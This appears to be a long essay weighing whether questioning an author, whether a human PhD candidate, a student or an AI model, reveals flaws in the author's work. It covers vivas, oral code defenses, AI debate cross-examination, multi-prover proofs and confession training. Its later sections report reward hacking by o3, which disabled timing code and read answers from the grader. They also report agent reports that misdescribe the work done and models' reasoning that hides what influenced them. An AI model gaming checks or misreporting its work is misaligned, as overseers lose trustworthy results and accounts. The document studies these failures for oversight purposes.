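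Later that year a rumor spread among physicists that the theses and articles were a hoax. The brothers insisted that they were serious. The theses drew on several real and difficult areas of mathematical physics, but critics mainly complained that nothing connected them. The mathematical physicist John Baez saw plausible technical phrases with no logic holding them together. Roman Jackiw, an MIT physicist who had examined Igor, told the New York Times that he had found some originality and some familiarity with the jargon, and that he asked for no more than that. A report for the French research agency CNRS, which became public in 2010, concluded that the theses had no scientific value.

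If the critics were right, this was an extreme global flaw, and two defenses failed to settle whether it existed. The defenses were of some use, since Igor's first result and the low grades suggest that the examiners had doubts. But they resolved their doubts about Igor by relying on journal referees, who had only the text and approved the articles. The editors of one of the journals later said that it should not have published its article. The case is therefore evidence against careful reading as much as against questioning.

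Jackiw's standard may explain part of what went wrong, because familiarity with the jargon is a property of the speaker rather than the thesis. An examiner could instead ask, "Which result from your second chapter does the argument in your fourth chapter need, and where do you use it?" If the thesis is coherent, its author could point to a line, and the examiner could then check whether the argument really depends on it. But in a field this specialized, few examiners can check this, and two who can may disagree about whether the step is valid.

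### What happens behind closed doors

Critics of the British viva argue that its results also depend too much on who the examiners are. In *Quality and equality in British PhD assessment* (2013, first published in 2003), Morley, Leonard and David complain that universities rarely make clear how much the viva should count. At some, a candidate with a satisfactory thesis could fail because of a poor viva, and at many, a good viva could make up for a somewhat unsatisfactory thesis. Supervisors largely chose the examiners, and Morley and colleagues knew of two married professors at different universities who regularly examined, and passed, each other's students. Universities traditionally kept no record of the discussion, and candidates could appeal against faulty procedure but not against the judgment.

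Vivas also varied greatly in length. In a survey that Morley and colleagues cite, 43 percent of natural science candidates had vivas of two to three hours, compared with 15 percent of candidates in the arts, humanities and social sciences. More than a quarter of the second group had an hour or less, which leaves little time to follow an answer from one chapter into another.

*Student experiences of the ‘closed-door’ PhD and doctorate level viva voce* (Stephenson, Jackson and Wilkes, 2023) reviewed eight studies of candidates' experiences. Some candidates praised examiners who had read the thesis closely and gave them time to think. Others described aggressive questioning, sometimes about trivial points. Failure alone doesn't explain these complaints, because 88 percent of the candidates had passed outright or with minor corrections. Candidates also disagreed about fairness. In one study 82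 percent thought their viva had been fair, while in another 11 of 18 thought theirs had not.

Complaints about examiners who seemed not to know the thesis matter most for finding global flaws, because an examiner who has missed the main theme can't ask how the chapters support it. One successful candidate said the examiners never addressed the thesis's main theme, and wondered whether they had read it. In an Irish study, 20 percent of candidates were dissatisfied with how well the internal examiner understood the thesis, and 14 percent with how well the external examiner did. Candidates may misjudge an examiner's understanding, since a good question about a weakness can feel like a misunderstanding.

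Most of this evidence consists of recollections and anecdotes, so it shows that bad vivas happen but not how often they happen or how often they lead to wrong verdicts. To measure the rate of wrong verdicts, researchers would need a second panel to judge the same candidate, or at least a recording of the candidate's answers.

### Pressure and correct answers

A bad answer can mislead a reviewer as easily as a good one. Experiments on courtroom questioning show how this might happen. In a study published in 2011 by the psychologists Tim Valentine and Katie Maras, adults watched a film of a crime, answered questions about it and were later cross-examined. Cross-examination is meant to cast doubt on what a witness has already said, often through leading questions. Many participants changed some of their answers, including correct ones, and their accounts became less accurate. Rachel Zajac and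 Harlene Hayne had earlier found a similar effect in young children.

These witnesses had no reason to lie and simply gave way. Some AI models also abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. A nervous designer might do the same, even if their order system works correctly. Suppose the designer says that the payment program ignores repeated order numbers, and the reviewer replies, "Are you sure? Surely the second message charges the customer again." If the designer backs down, the reviewer will record a double charge that cannot happen.

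The comparison with witnesses has limits, because a designer can open the program and look instead of relying on a memory of something seen once. The reviewer can therefore ask a question that does not hint at an answer, such as "What does the payment program do with the second message?", and then ask to see the relevant lines. Persistence is still useful, as the question about parcels showed, but the reviewer should check a retraction made under pressure as carefully as a confident claim.

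### Rubrics, chairs and recordings

Defenders of oral examinations reply that better procedures can fix much of this. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, cite research in which oral examinations became more reliable when examiners followed a shared rubric, a written guide to what earns each score. Stephenson and colleagues recommend criteria for each discipline, training for examiners and the chair, and audio recordings that a candidate could use in an appeal. They also suggest comparing the examiners' reports from before and after the viva to check that one examiner has not simply overruled the other. Morley and colleagues had also asked for a record of every viva and for national statistics on failures and appeals.

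A chair can stop an examiner from bullying a candidate, but usually isn't expert enough to notice a wrong answer. A recording lets a second expert check an answer against the thesis. A rubric makes examiners more likely to agree, but they may agree on the wrong thing. If it gives marks for a "clear and confident explanation", every examiner could give full marks to a designer who wrongly says that resending makes the system safe.

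Mikhelson (2026), in *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, accepts that face-to-face oral exams often measure public speaking and composure along with knowledge, and proposes typed conversations with an AI examiner instead. He argues that candidates can be asked different questions, because fairness requires only that everyone be held to the same standard. In computerized admissions and licensing tests, each question already depends on the candidate's previous answers.

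This reply is good in principle, but those tests use questions whose difficulty the testers have measured on many earlier candidates. Nobody has measured the difficulty of a question that an examiner has just made up about one thesis, and this may matter a lot in practice. In a computing course with 628 students, staff gave each student two five-minute oral examinations, and the two scores correlated at only 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

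### AI examiners and student code

Programming courses offer a better test of the skeptics' view, because teachers can score a student's program separately from the student's explanation of it. Even before AI tools could write programs, students who wrote working programs often explained them poorly. In a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues, about a third of beginners whose programs had passed automated tests struggled to explain their own code. These students are like the designer who reused a good payment program without knowing why it worked.

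AI tools have widened the gap between the quality of a piece of work and its author's understanding of it. Students in Ipeirotis and Rizakos's course on managing AI products at New York University handed in thoughtful project analyses but often could not explain a single decision in them. The instructors therefore built an AI examiner that questions each student aloud. Three AI models then grade the transcript, read one another's reasoning and revise their scores. The system examined 36 students in one term and 37 in the next.

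In the first term, the three models gave identical scores on only 29 percent of the items before exchanging assessments and on 74 percent afterwards. Ipeirotis and Rizakos caution that this agreement does not make the grades correct, since the models may have converged on the same mistake. Some of the early scores may also have reflected the examiner's faults. In the first term, 31 percent of its turns contained two or more separate questions, which tests memory and composure as much as understanding. After a software fix, that figure fell to 11 percent, and the share of students who found the examination more stressful than a written one fell from 83 to 63 percent. Several other things changed between the terms, so the fix may not fully explain these declines.

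This examiner received only a description of each project, so it could detect contradictions between a student's answers but couldn't compare them with the project itself. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes a prototype that reads the work and judges whether the student wrote it. In the one published demonstration, the author of a 2012 undergraduate essay answered questions about it, and the prototype reported 95 percent confidence that this person had written it. No impostor took the test, so the demonstration doesn't show whether one would have scored lower.

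AI-written code usually comes with comments, plain-English notes describing what each part does, and a student could pass a defense by reading them aloud. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), Larry Engelhardt, a physicist at Francis Marion University, describes his plan to make this harder by removing all the comments before a ten-minute defense, starting in the fall of 2026. In the order system, a comment might read "ignore repeated orders". Without it, the designer has to find the lines that compare order numbers and explain what they do.

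Engelhardt admits that a student could give the stripped code to an AI system the night before and rehearse an explanation. He relies mainly on follow-up questions that depend on the student's last answer, such as which graphs would change if the mass doubled. Before he had the tool for removing comments, he used such defenses for one semester, in courses of three and five students. His impression was that a few minutes of questioning separated real understanding from a performance. But a teacher of five students knows them well, so the same questions might reveal less to an examiner who doesn't know the students.

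One part of his design does concern the work. Students must explain why anyone should believe their results, and they fail if they can't do this adequately, whatever their other scores. A good answer names a check that the examiner can repeat, such as running the program on a problem with a known solution.

### 247 students and three exercises

The largest of these experiments took place in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, report that an AI system examined all 247 students on their submitted programs, in 546 sittings over three exercises. Students were allowed to use AI tools to write the programs.

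In each sitting, the student had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions. The examiner, an AI model that had read the student's program, tied each question to particular lines and made the next one harder or easier depending on the answer. Topics included design choices, unusual inputs, and how separate files interact. The examiner could also propose a change to the program and ask what would happen, or ask the student to explain a flaw the examiner had noticed.

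In one sitting, the student's program had to respond to three kinds of signal, short notices that an operating system sends to a running program. The program held signals back during each round and handled them at the end. The examiner asked how it guaranteed that its output would be in the right order, whichever signals were waiting. The student explained that one function always checked for the first kind, then the second, then the third, so the order of arrival didn't matter. This answer earned 5 out of 5. The question was a small test of whether the student understood how parts of the program fit together, because the answer depended on both holding the signals back and the order in which the function checked them.

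Two other AI agents did the grading. One scored the quality of the code without seeing the conversation. The other scored the conversation without direct access to the code, though it saw the examiner's scores and the lines of code the examiner had quoted. This separation was meant to stop good code from raising the oral score, or a fluent defense from raising the code score. Sarne and colleagues then compared both scores with each student's average grade across the rest of the degree.

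| Correlation between | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral score and code quality | -0.014 | -0.106 | -0.073 |
| Oral score and grade average | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.419 |
| Code quality and grade average | 0.068 | -0.004 | 0.045 |

Sarne and colleagues had chosen the third exercise for their main test because it was the only one on which the whole class was due to be examined. On all three exercises, students who explained their programs well tended to be good students, but their programs were no better than anyone else's. One student's code showed strong signs of having been written by AI, yet the student explained it in detail and scored 92. Another could not explain a line that ended a loop, insisted that the loop kept running, and scored 69.

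The skeptics would predict this low correlation, but several features of the study also made it likely. Most importantly, the oral score was meant to measure how well students could explain what their code did and why, and the researchers predicted that it would not simply repeat the code score. A student who correctly described a fault in their own program could earn a high oral score and a low code score. A reviewer would have learned a great deal about the program from that answer, but the mismatched scores would lower the correlation.

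The programs were also too similar in quality. The median score was 100 on the two exercises with automated tests, and code quality scores varied much less than oral scores. If nearly all the programs are good, even a perfect method of detecting bad ones would identify few. AI tools may have caused some of this similarity by giving weak and strong students equally good code.

Both scores were also noisy, which pulls their correlation toward zero. A student's oral scores on two different exercises correlated at 0.313, and their code quality scores at 0.388. In the worst case, where all of this inconsistency is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.1 (0.3 × √(0.313 × 0.388)), which a study of 216 students could easily miss. Little of the noise in the oral scores came from the grader, which gave nearly the same scores when it regraded the same transcripts. A rubric and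 a transcript can therefore make grading consistent even if a 16-minute conversation doesn't measure the student consistently.

On the third exercise, the AI reviewer wrongly lowered the student's code quality score in 148 of 216 cases because of a faulty file that the course staff had supplied. Correcting this moved the correlation from -0.073 to 0.002, so the conclusion stayed the same. But a reviewer that marks students down for the staff's errors is a shaky standard for judging the oral score.

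No human examiner graded the same students for comparison, and all three agents normally used the same AI model. The correlation with grade averages is somewhat reassuring, because the system never saw those grades. Longer answers earned higher scores, possibly because the grader rewarded fluency, but controlling for length reduced the correlation with grades only from about 0.42 to 0.35. The grader might still have rewarded some other quality of good students' writing.

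The study is fairly good evidence that an overall oral score is a better measure of the student than of the program. It doesn't show whether a particular wrong answer tends to indicate a particular fault, which a design reviewer needs to know. To find out, researchers could plant global flaws in some of the programs, ask about the affected connections, and count how often the answers revealed the flaws.

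### How much an answer should change a reviewer's mind

A reviewer can learn something about the work even from an answer that is mainly evidence about the speaker, because people who misunderstand their own designs probably build more faults into them. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 percent of works have a global flaw. Suppose also that authors fail a question about fit in 50 percent of the flawed works, and in 10 percent of the sound ones because they are nervous or have forgotten something.

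Out of 1,000 works, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound. Authors fail the question in 100 of the flawed works and 80 of the sound ones. A failed answer therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 100 in 180, or about 56 percent. Authors answer well in the other 100 flawed works and 720 sound ones, so a good answer lowers the chance to 100 in 820, or about 12 percent.

A failed answer is much more informative than a good one. With these numbers, a reviewer with time to inspect only 180 works closely would find 100 flaws by choosing those whose authors failed, compared with about 36 by choosing at random. But the other 100 flaws, half of the total, would be in works whose authors answered well, so a good answer is a poor reason to skip a close inspection.

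The result depends on how much authors' behavior differs between flawed and sound works. The other rows of this table are also invented, and all of them assume that 20 percent of works are flawed.

| Situation | Authors of flawed works who fail | Authors of sound works who fail | Chance of a flaw after a failed answer | Chance of a flaw after a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
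| Hostile questioning unsettles everyone | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Authors can talk their way past most questions | 20% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| Someone checks each answer against the work | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

Hostile questioning mostly makes failed answers less informative, because so many authors whose work is sound now fail too. Fluency affects the good answers instead, which then barely lower the chance of a flaw. If authors failed equally often whether their work was flawed or sound, the chance would stay at 20 percent however they answered. In the last row, "failing" means that the answer is wrong or unsupported when someone checks it against the work. Checking catches authors who sincerely believe something false, and it also lets nervous authors pass if their answers were right.

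Asking more questions helps less when the answers depend on the same belief, as they often do. Two good answers to independent questions would lower the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to about 7 percent. But a designer who wrongly thinks that the payment program ignores repeats will give reassuring answers about both a lost acknowledgment and a message that the network delivers twice, so the second answer adds almost nothing to the first. One look at the payment program would show that both are wrong.

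## The case for questioning an AI author

A human author usually sits for one examination, tires after an hour or two and remembers every question. An AI author has none of these limits. Supporters of questioning AI authors therefore think a judge (the person or model that must reach a verdict on the work) could learn more from them than examiners have learned from people.

### What copying makes possible

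A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, a fixed set of numbers. Most of its information about the current job is in a text record of its instructions, the files it has read and the conversation so far. Anyone with access to both can start a second copy from the same point, or delete the end of the record and continue from an earlier one.

Questioning copies of an AI author in parallel saves time. The A-7E flight software had 23 submodules for the aircraft's devices, which form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. At five minutes per question, a single designer would need about 21 hours to answer one question about every pair, and another 148 hours for the groups of three. A judge could put all 2,024 questions to separate copies at once. Somebody would still have to assess the answers, so the judge would need a quick way to pick out the suspicious ones.

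A judge can also return an AI author to an earlier point in the questioning, which isn't possible with a human. The nervous designer in the previous section gave up a correct answer because the reviewer insisted that a second message must charge the customer again. If the designer were an AI, the judge could go back to the moment before that remark and ask a neutral question instead, or put the neutral question to 50 copies and the leading one to 50 others. If nearly all of the first group gave the same answer and half of the second group abandoned it, the judge would know that the pressure changed the answers.

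Rewording a question also works better with an AI author, because a fresh copy has no record of the earlier versions. A human designer who hears the same question three times will probably repeat the first answer. The judge can ask one copy what the payment program does with a repeated message, another which events can cause a charge, and a third how a customer might end up paying twice.

### Separate copies and the double charge

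The most promising use of copies is to look for contradictions between their answers, because a copy can't adjust its answer to fit one it hasn't seen. Suppose an AI author wrote both programs in the original order system, the one that charges twice. The judge asks one copy to list everything the order program needs the payment program to do, and it answers that the payment program must ignore repeated messages. The judge asks another copy what the payment program does when a message arrives, and it answers that the program charges the customer and sends an acknowledgment.

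These answers conflict, and the judge found the conflict without thinking of a lost acknowledgment. This is an advantage because the hardest part for a lone reviewer was thinking of the right scenario. Parnas and Weiss had their reviewers check similar lists of assumptions, but a person had to study the documents for each one.

An author who answered both questions in a row might notice the problem and say that the payment program charges for each *new* message. The judge would then hear consistent answers and have to open the program to learn that this one was false.

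A contradiction doesn't prove that the work has a flaw. The payment program might check for repeats, and the second copy might have left that out. But the judge now has only one short passage to read.

If both copies wrongly answer that the payment program ignores repeated orders, their answers will match and the judge won't learn of the mistake. Copies of one model are more likely than two people to share a mistake, because they had the same training. The judge can reduce this risk by giving the second copy the text of the payment program, but a comment in the file that reads "ignores repeated orders" could still mislead every copy in the same way. A copy that answers by reading the file is also acting more as a careful reader than as an author.

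### Cross-examination in AI debates

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. In late 2019 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested rules for such debates, using people in place of the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Early, loosely structured debates missed that target even when smart judges spent about an hour on them, partly because dishonest debaters used vague words and later changed what they meant by them.

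The team's 2020 account of this work includes an example about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims that there are five, because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. The debater can answer a challenge to the first half by listing 2, 3 and 5, and a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Each half holds up on its own, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

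The remedy was a rule called cross-examination. The opponent may question an earlier copy of the debater, saved before the argument reached this point, and quote the answer to the judge. That copy has no information about which half the opponent will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The opponent asks whether "between" includes the endpoints. If it doesn't, the second half is false, because only 7 lies between 5 and 10. If it does, the two halves overlap and can't simply be added. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the inconsistency.

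The same trick could hide the double charge. An AI author might argue that each order produces one message and the payment program charges once per message, so each customer pays once. The first claim is true only if a message and its repeats count as one message, and the second only if they count as several. A judge could ask an earlier copy, "If the order program sends the same request twice, is that one message or two?" Either answer makes one of the claims false.

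Since people can't be copied, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues approximated the rule by having debaters replay part of a debate. They found this promising in several examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement. They also described a problem the rule does not solve, in which a dishonest debater offers an argument so long that neither side can find the error in it. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still not know which question to ask. An AI author's codebase or plan could easily be that long.

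### What two provers can do that one cannot

The hope for separate copies also rests on a theorem. Computer scientists study a checker with limited time who can choose questions at random, and a prover with unlimited computing power who may be lying. By questioning one prover, the checker can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers who cannot communicate can convince the checker of any claim that has a proof of up to exponential length. Most theorists believe this covers many more claims than one prover can. If stating a claim takes 100 symbols, its proof could have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about a million trillion trillion, and the checker would read almost none of them.

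*Lecture 26*, notes from a University of Maryland course, defines the standard for such provers. They can always convince the checker of a true claim, but their chance of convincing it of a false one is at most one half, whatever they say. Ten rounds with fresh random questions reduce that chance to at most 1 in 1,024.

The second prover is useful because it stops the first from improvising. A written proof is fixed, but a lying prover can fit each answer to the questions asked so far. So the checker asks the first prover about several places in the proof and the second about just one of them. The second prover doesn't know the other questions, so it can't match a story the first has made up to suit them. To avoid contradictions, both have to answer as if reading from the same fixed document. The 1988 paper that introduced such proofs compares this to checking the alibi of two suspects in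 separate rooms.

But two liars could give consistent answers by agreeing on a complete false document in advance. In the theorem, the checker catches them by also testing whether small pieces of the document obey the exact rules for a valid proof.

Real models break several of the theorem's assumptions. Most seriously, identical copies may share an error. Their answers then resemble the liars' agreed document, though no copy is lying. The theorem's checker could still expose the error by testing it against exact rules. A judge can do something similar only by reading or running the payment program. A judge who can't do either may become more confident in a false answer as more copies repeat it.

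The theorem also requires the provers to write the proof in a special code, in which even one false step causes errors in a large share of places, so random questions have a good chance of finding one. Ordinary designs aren't written in such a code. If one of the 253 connections between the flight software's submodules is faulty, questions about ten of them chosen at random have only a 4 percent chance of reaching it.

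Finally, honest provers in the theorem never make mistakes. Real copies of a model can disagree because a question was ambiguous or because their wording is partly random, so some contradictions will be false alarms.

### Separating pairs of liars

Psychologists have tested a version of the two-suspects idea on people. *Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, describes a 2009 experiment in which some pairs had lunch together at a restaurant and others only pretended they had. Every pair had time to prepare. An interviewer then questioned the members of each pair separately, starting with predictable questions such as what they did in the restaurant. Later the interviewer asked where the closest diners had sat and which of the two had finished eating first, and had each person sketch the room.

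The researchers tried to identify the liars by how well each pair's accounts matched. They did no better than chance with the predictable questions but classified up to 80 percent of the pairs correctly with the unexpected ones, because pairs of liars matched less well in their sketches and their answers about the layout.

This suggests that people questioned separately also need to be asked questions they don't expect. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, explain that lying pairs rehearse a simple story, so their accounts are often as consistent as those of honest pairs, who rely on memory, which drops and adds details. When observers judged pairs who hadn't been asked unexpected questions, their accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 70 percent in one study of adults. In studies that used unexpected questions or similar techniques, accuracy ranged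 from about 60 to 100 percent.

Unexpected questions were less helpful to interviewers who had to decide on the spot whether someone was lying. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), ten interviewers questioned 120 students, half of whom were lying about an errand on campus.

| Type of question | Interviewers' accuracy |
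|---|---|
| Predictable | 48% |
| Unexpected, about planning | 50% |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 65% |

With only 40 interviews of each type, even 65 percent accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. Other people who read the transcripts were more accurate when the questions had been unexpected. The students were also questioned one at a time, so the interviewers had no second account to compare. Both points somewhat strengthen the case for questioning AI authors, since a judge can always get a transcript and question a second copy of the AI.

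AI authors would be harder to catch in another respect, because two copies of the same model might invent the same details. Both might say the nearest diners sat at a table by the window, where two people inventing an answer would probably differ. The liars in these experiments also knew the truth. Two people who honestly misremembered the restaurant in the same way would have passed, and so would two copies with the same false belief about the payment program.

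### Models that cross-examine models

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one language model could expose another's errors by questioning it. The first model made a factual claim in answer to a trivia question. An examiner model then asked about the claim, followed up for up to five turns and decided whether the claim was correct. The examiner had no reference works, so it had to rely on contradictions in the answers and on its own training. A typical examination had six or seven questions.

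The table shows the results when the same 2023 version of ChatGPT played both roles. The researchers examined each claim three times and used the majority result. For the last column, they had the model make false claims on purpose.

| Source of the trivia questions | Errors caught by asking "Are you sure?" | Errors caught by cross-examination | Deliberate falsehoods caught by cross-examination |
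|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25% | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 81% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 76% | 94% |
| PopQA | 36% | 84% | 94% |

Cross-examination caught far more errors than a simple challenge did, and between 82 and 87 percent of the claims that the examiner rejected were errors. It also caught more falsehoods than sincere errors in every set. This may be partly because some of the falsehoods were absurd, such as one that placed a French town in Antarctica. But we would also expect the gap if a model's answers are less consistent when it defends a false claim despite having the correct information.

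Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success, but they appear to compare three examinations with follow-ups against one without. Their figures for GPT-3, an older model, suggest that repeating the examination helped more. On a 100-point measure that combines errors caught and false alarms avoided, a single examination with follow-ups scored only 0.2 to 3.9 points higher than one without, while repeating the examination added about 4 to 10 points. This strengthens the case for questioning an AI author, because copies of it can be examined repeatedly at little cost.

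The researchers also read 96 of the examinations closely. In about 80 percent of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the first model had given at least one other wrong answer. For example, when asked how many corners an octahedron has, it repeated its mistaken claim that there are eight. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may hold sets of false beliefs that agree with one another. This shared-error problem appeared even on simple facts.

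These models are now far out of date. The experiment also did not use separate copies, so the model being examined had access to its earlier answers, which could have helped it stay consistent. Fresh copies might have contradicted one another more often. Trivia also differs from a large work because a judge can check answers about the work against its text.

Later work has tried to improve the questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks a model's explanation into short statements, looks for statements that connect, and turns the connections into yes-or-no questions. In one example, a model has to identify which of two guests at a charity dinner is giving, the one who donates items for auction or the one who hands out flyers. Its explanation states that donating items is giving, but its answer is the guest with the flyers. The system then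 generates a question about whether donating the items implies that the first guest is giving. This is close to a question about fit, because it connects a fact to the conclusion that should follow from it.

Human evaluators gave the top mark to 18 of 40 questions (45 percent) from the best version of the new system, compared with 23 of 60 (38.3 percent) from the best method that used only a language model. The test covered 20 explanations, and the difference could easily be chance. The new system's clearer advantage is that many of its failures produced no usable question, so a program can detect and discard them. After unusable questions were removed from both sets, 18 of the new system's 28 questions had earned the top mark, compared with 23 of 56 for the other method.

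The evaluators rated the questions, not the contradictions they uncovered, so the study can't show how many errors such a system would catch. But it suggests that copying an author is easier than finding good questions to ask it. When versions of the system had to write three questions about an explanation instead of one, the share with top marks fell from 37.5 to 21.7 percent. No explanation was longer than four sentences.

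### Asking a model to admit its faults

A judge could also ask an AI author what is wrong with its work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes asking OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the grading system's memory and disabled the code that would have timed it properly. METR then asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

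Asking o3 afterwards worked better here than instructing it beforehand. It admitted at once that it had knowingly broken the rules, which a human designer would have an obvious reason to deny. On another task, METR told o3 not to cheat, and it still planned to in most of its attempts.

But o3 had described the trick openly in its code, so METR already knew the answer. To learn whether the question could reveal hidden cheating, a judge would also need to know how often o3 says "no" about honest work. And on some other tasks where it cheated, o3 reliably said it had done what users wanted.

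OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to make such admissions. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report, or confession, listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgments. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

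In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9 percent if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

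In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The main answers got worse as the model learned to fool the scorer, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a false account that will convince the scorer. It calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little computing power and data.

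The failed confessions are the most relevant to global flaws, because in almost all of them the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized it had made a mistake. An AI author that wrongly believes the payment program ignores repeated messages has nothing to confess. The list of uncertainties might still help. If the AI author wrote, "I assumed that the payment program ignores repeated messages, but I did not check," the judge would know which lines to read, or could ask a fresh copy to read them.

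## The case that an AI author's answers say little about its work

A list of uncertainties helps a judge only if it matches what the model was unsure of when it did the work. Skeptics doubt that a judge can count on this. They see an AI system's account of its work as just another piece of writing, which may have little to do with how the system produced the work or whether the work is sound.

### An author that has only the text

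Suppose an AI author finishes the order system on Monday, and on Friday a judge asks why the payment program charges for every message. If someone saved the text record of Monday's work, the judge can question a copy of the model that has it. But the record of a long job can be too long for a model to take in at once, so the software running the model may shorten it. Many users instead open a new session and paste in the code. The model then reads the two programs and comes up with a reason, as any reader could.

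Naur's programmers remembered why they had built each part as they did, including the alternatives they had rejected. An AI author's rejected alternatives may exist only in the record. If the AI decided on Monday not to number the orders because the message format had no room for a number, a copy without the record can't tell the judge that, and might even propose numbering the orders as an obvious improvement.

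The reports that AI agents write at the end of a job are a poor substitute for the record of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, or five or six of the roughly 61 actions in an average session. Some omissions are expected, since a summary should leave out routine steps such as opening a folder. But the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A copy of the agent that has only the plan and the report might therefore defend a design that the agent abandoned.

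Perhaps a model can also draw on something besides text. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test of whether models have anything similar. The test used temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. A model can estimate its own temperature, but a different model given the same prompt and output estimated it just as accurately, so the first model did not need privileged access to answer.

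*Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) reports a similar comparison with code. GPT-3.5 wrote 60 short programs, and software generated 399 multiple-choice questions about them, such as where a loop ends or which values a variable takes. The models answering the questions received the task and the finished program, but no record of how GPT-3.5 had written it. GPT-3.5 answered 69 percent correctly. GPT-4, which had written none of the programs, answered 88 percent correctly, so skill at reading code mattered more than having written it.

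These models are long out of date, and the questions were about small details. But the experiment also supports the skeptics, because Lehtinen and colleagues had kept only programs that passed automated tests, so GPT-3.5 gave 122 wrong answers about programs that worked. In the earlier probability example, a failed answer was informative because authors seldom failed when their work was sound. A judge who treated each of GPT-3.5's failures as a sign of a flaw would have raised many false alarms.

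One reply is that it doesn't matter when the author acquired its understanding. Engelhardt argues, for example, that students who use AI to rehearse for a defense until they can handle follow-up questions about their own code have built the understanding the course was meant to teach. Similarly, if a fresh copy reads the order system and correctly works out what happens when an acknowledgment gets lost, when the network delivers a message twice, and when an order ships in two parcels, it has shown that it understands how the programs fit together. The programmers in Naur's group B had the compiler's text and extensive documentation, and still could not do as much with the compiler.

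This reply seems right about understanding, but it removes the reason to question the author itself. If the answers come from reading the code, the judge could ask a different model, which would be less likely to share whatever false belief caused the flaw. Only the author's record contains the designs the author rejected and the tests it chose to skip, so judges who want to ask about those should make sure someone saves the record.

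### Reasons that differ from causes

A model's stated reasons can differ from the actual causes of what it did, so even a complete record would not settle the matter. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the total is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

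This explanation misdescribed how the answer was produced but still justified it, since anyone can carry the 1 and confirm that the total is 95. The same could be true of a design. An AI author might number the orders only because similar programs in its training data did so, then explain correctly that the numbers prevent double charges. A judge who cares whether the work is sound can check that explanation against the payment program and ignore where it came from.

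False accounts of what an author did are more dangerous when the judge has to rely on them. Anthropic also asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. The model sometimes said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. They could have missed something, because their tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts. An AI author that says "I tested a lost acknowledgment and the customer paid once" might likewise be reporting a test that never happened, but the judge can ask for the output or run the test again.

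Other researchers have measured how often models leave out something that influenced their answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights and compared the results with those of a 2025 Anthropic study.

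| Model or type of hint | How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Anthropic's study | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in Anthropic's study | 39% |
| Lowest of Young's 12 models | 39.7% |
| Highest of Young's 12 models | 89.9% |
| Young's models, when the hint was the user's opinion | 53.9% |
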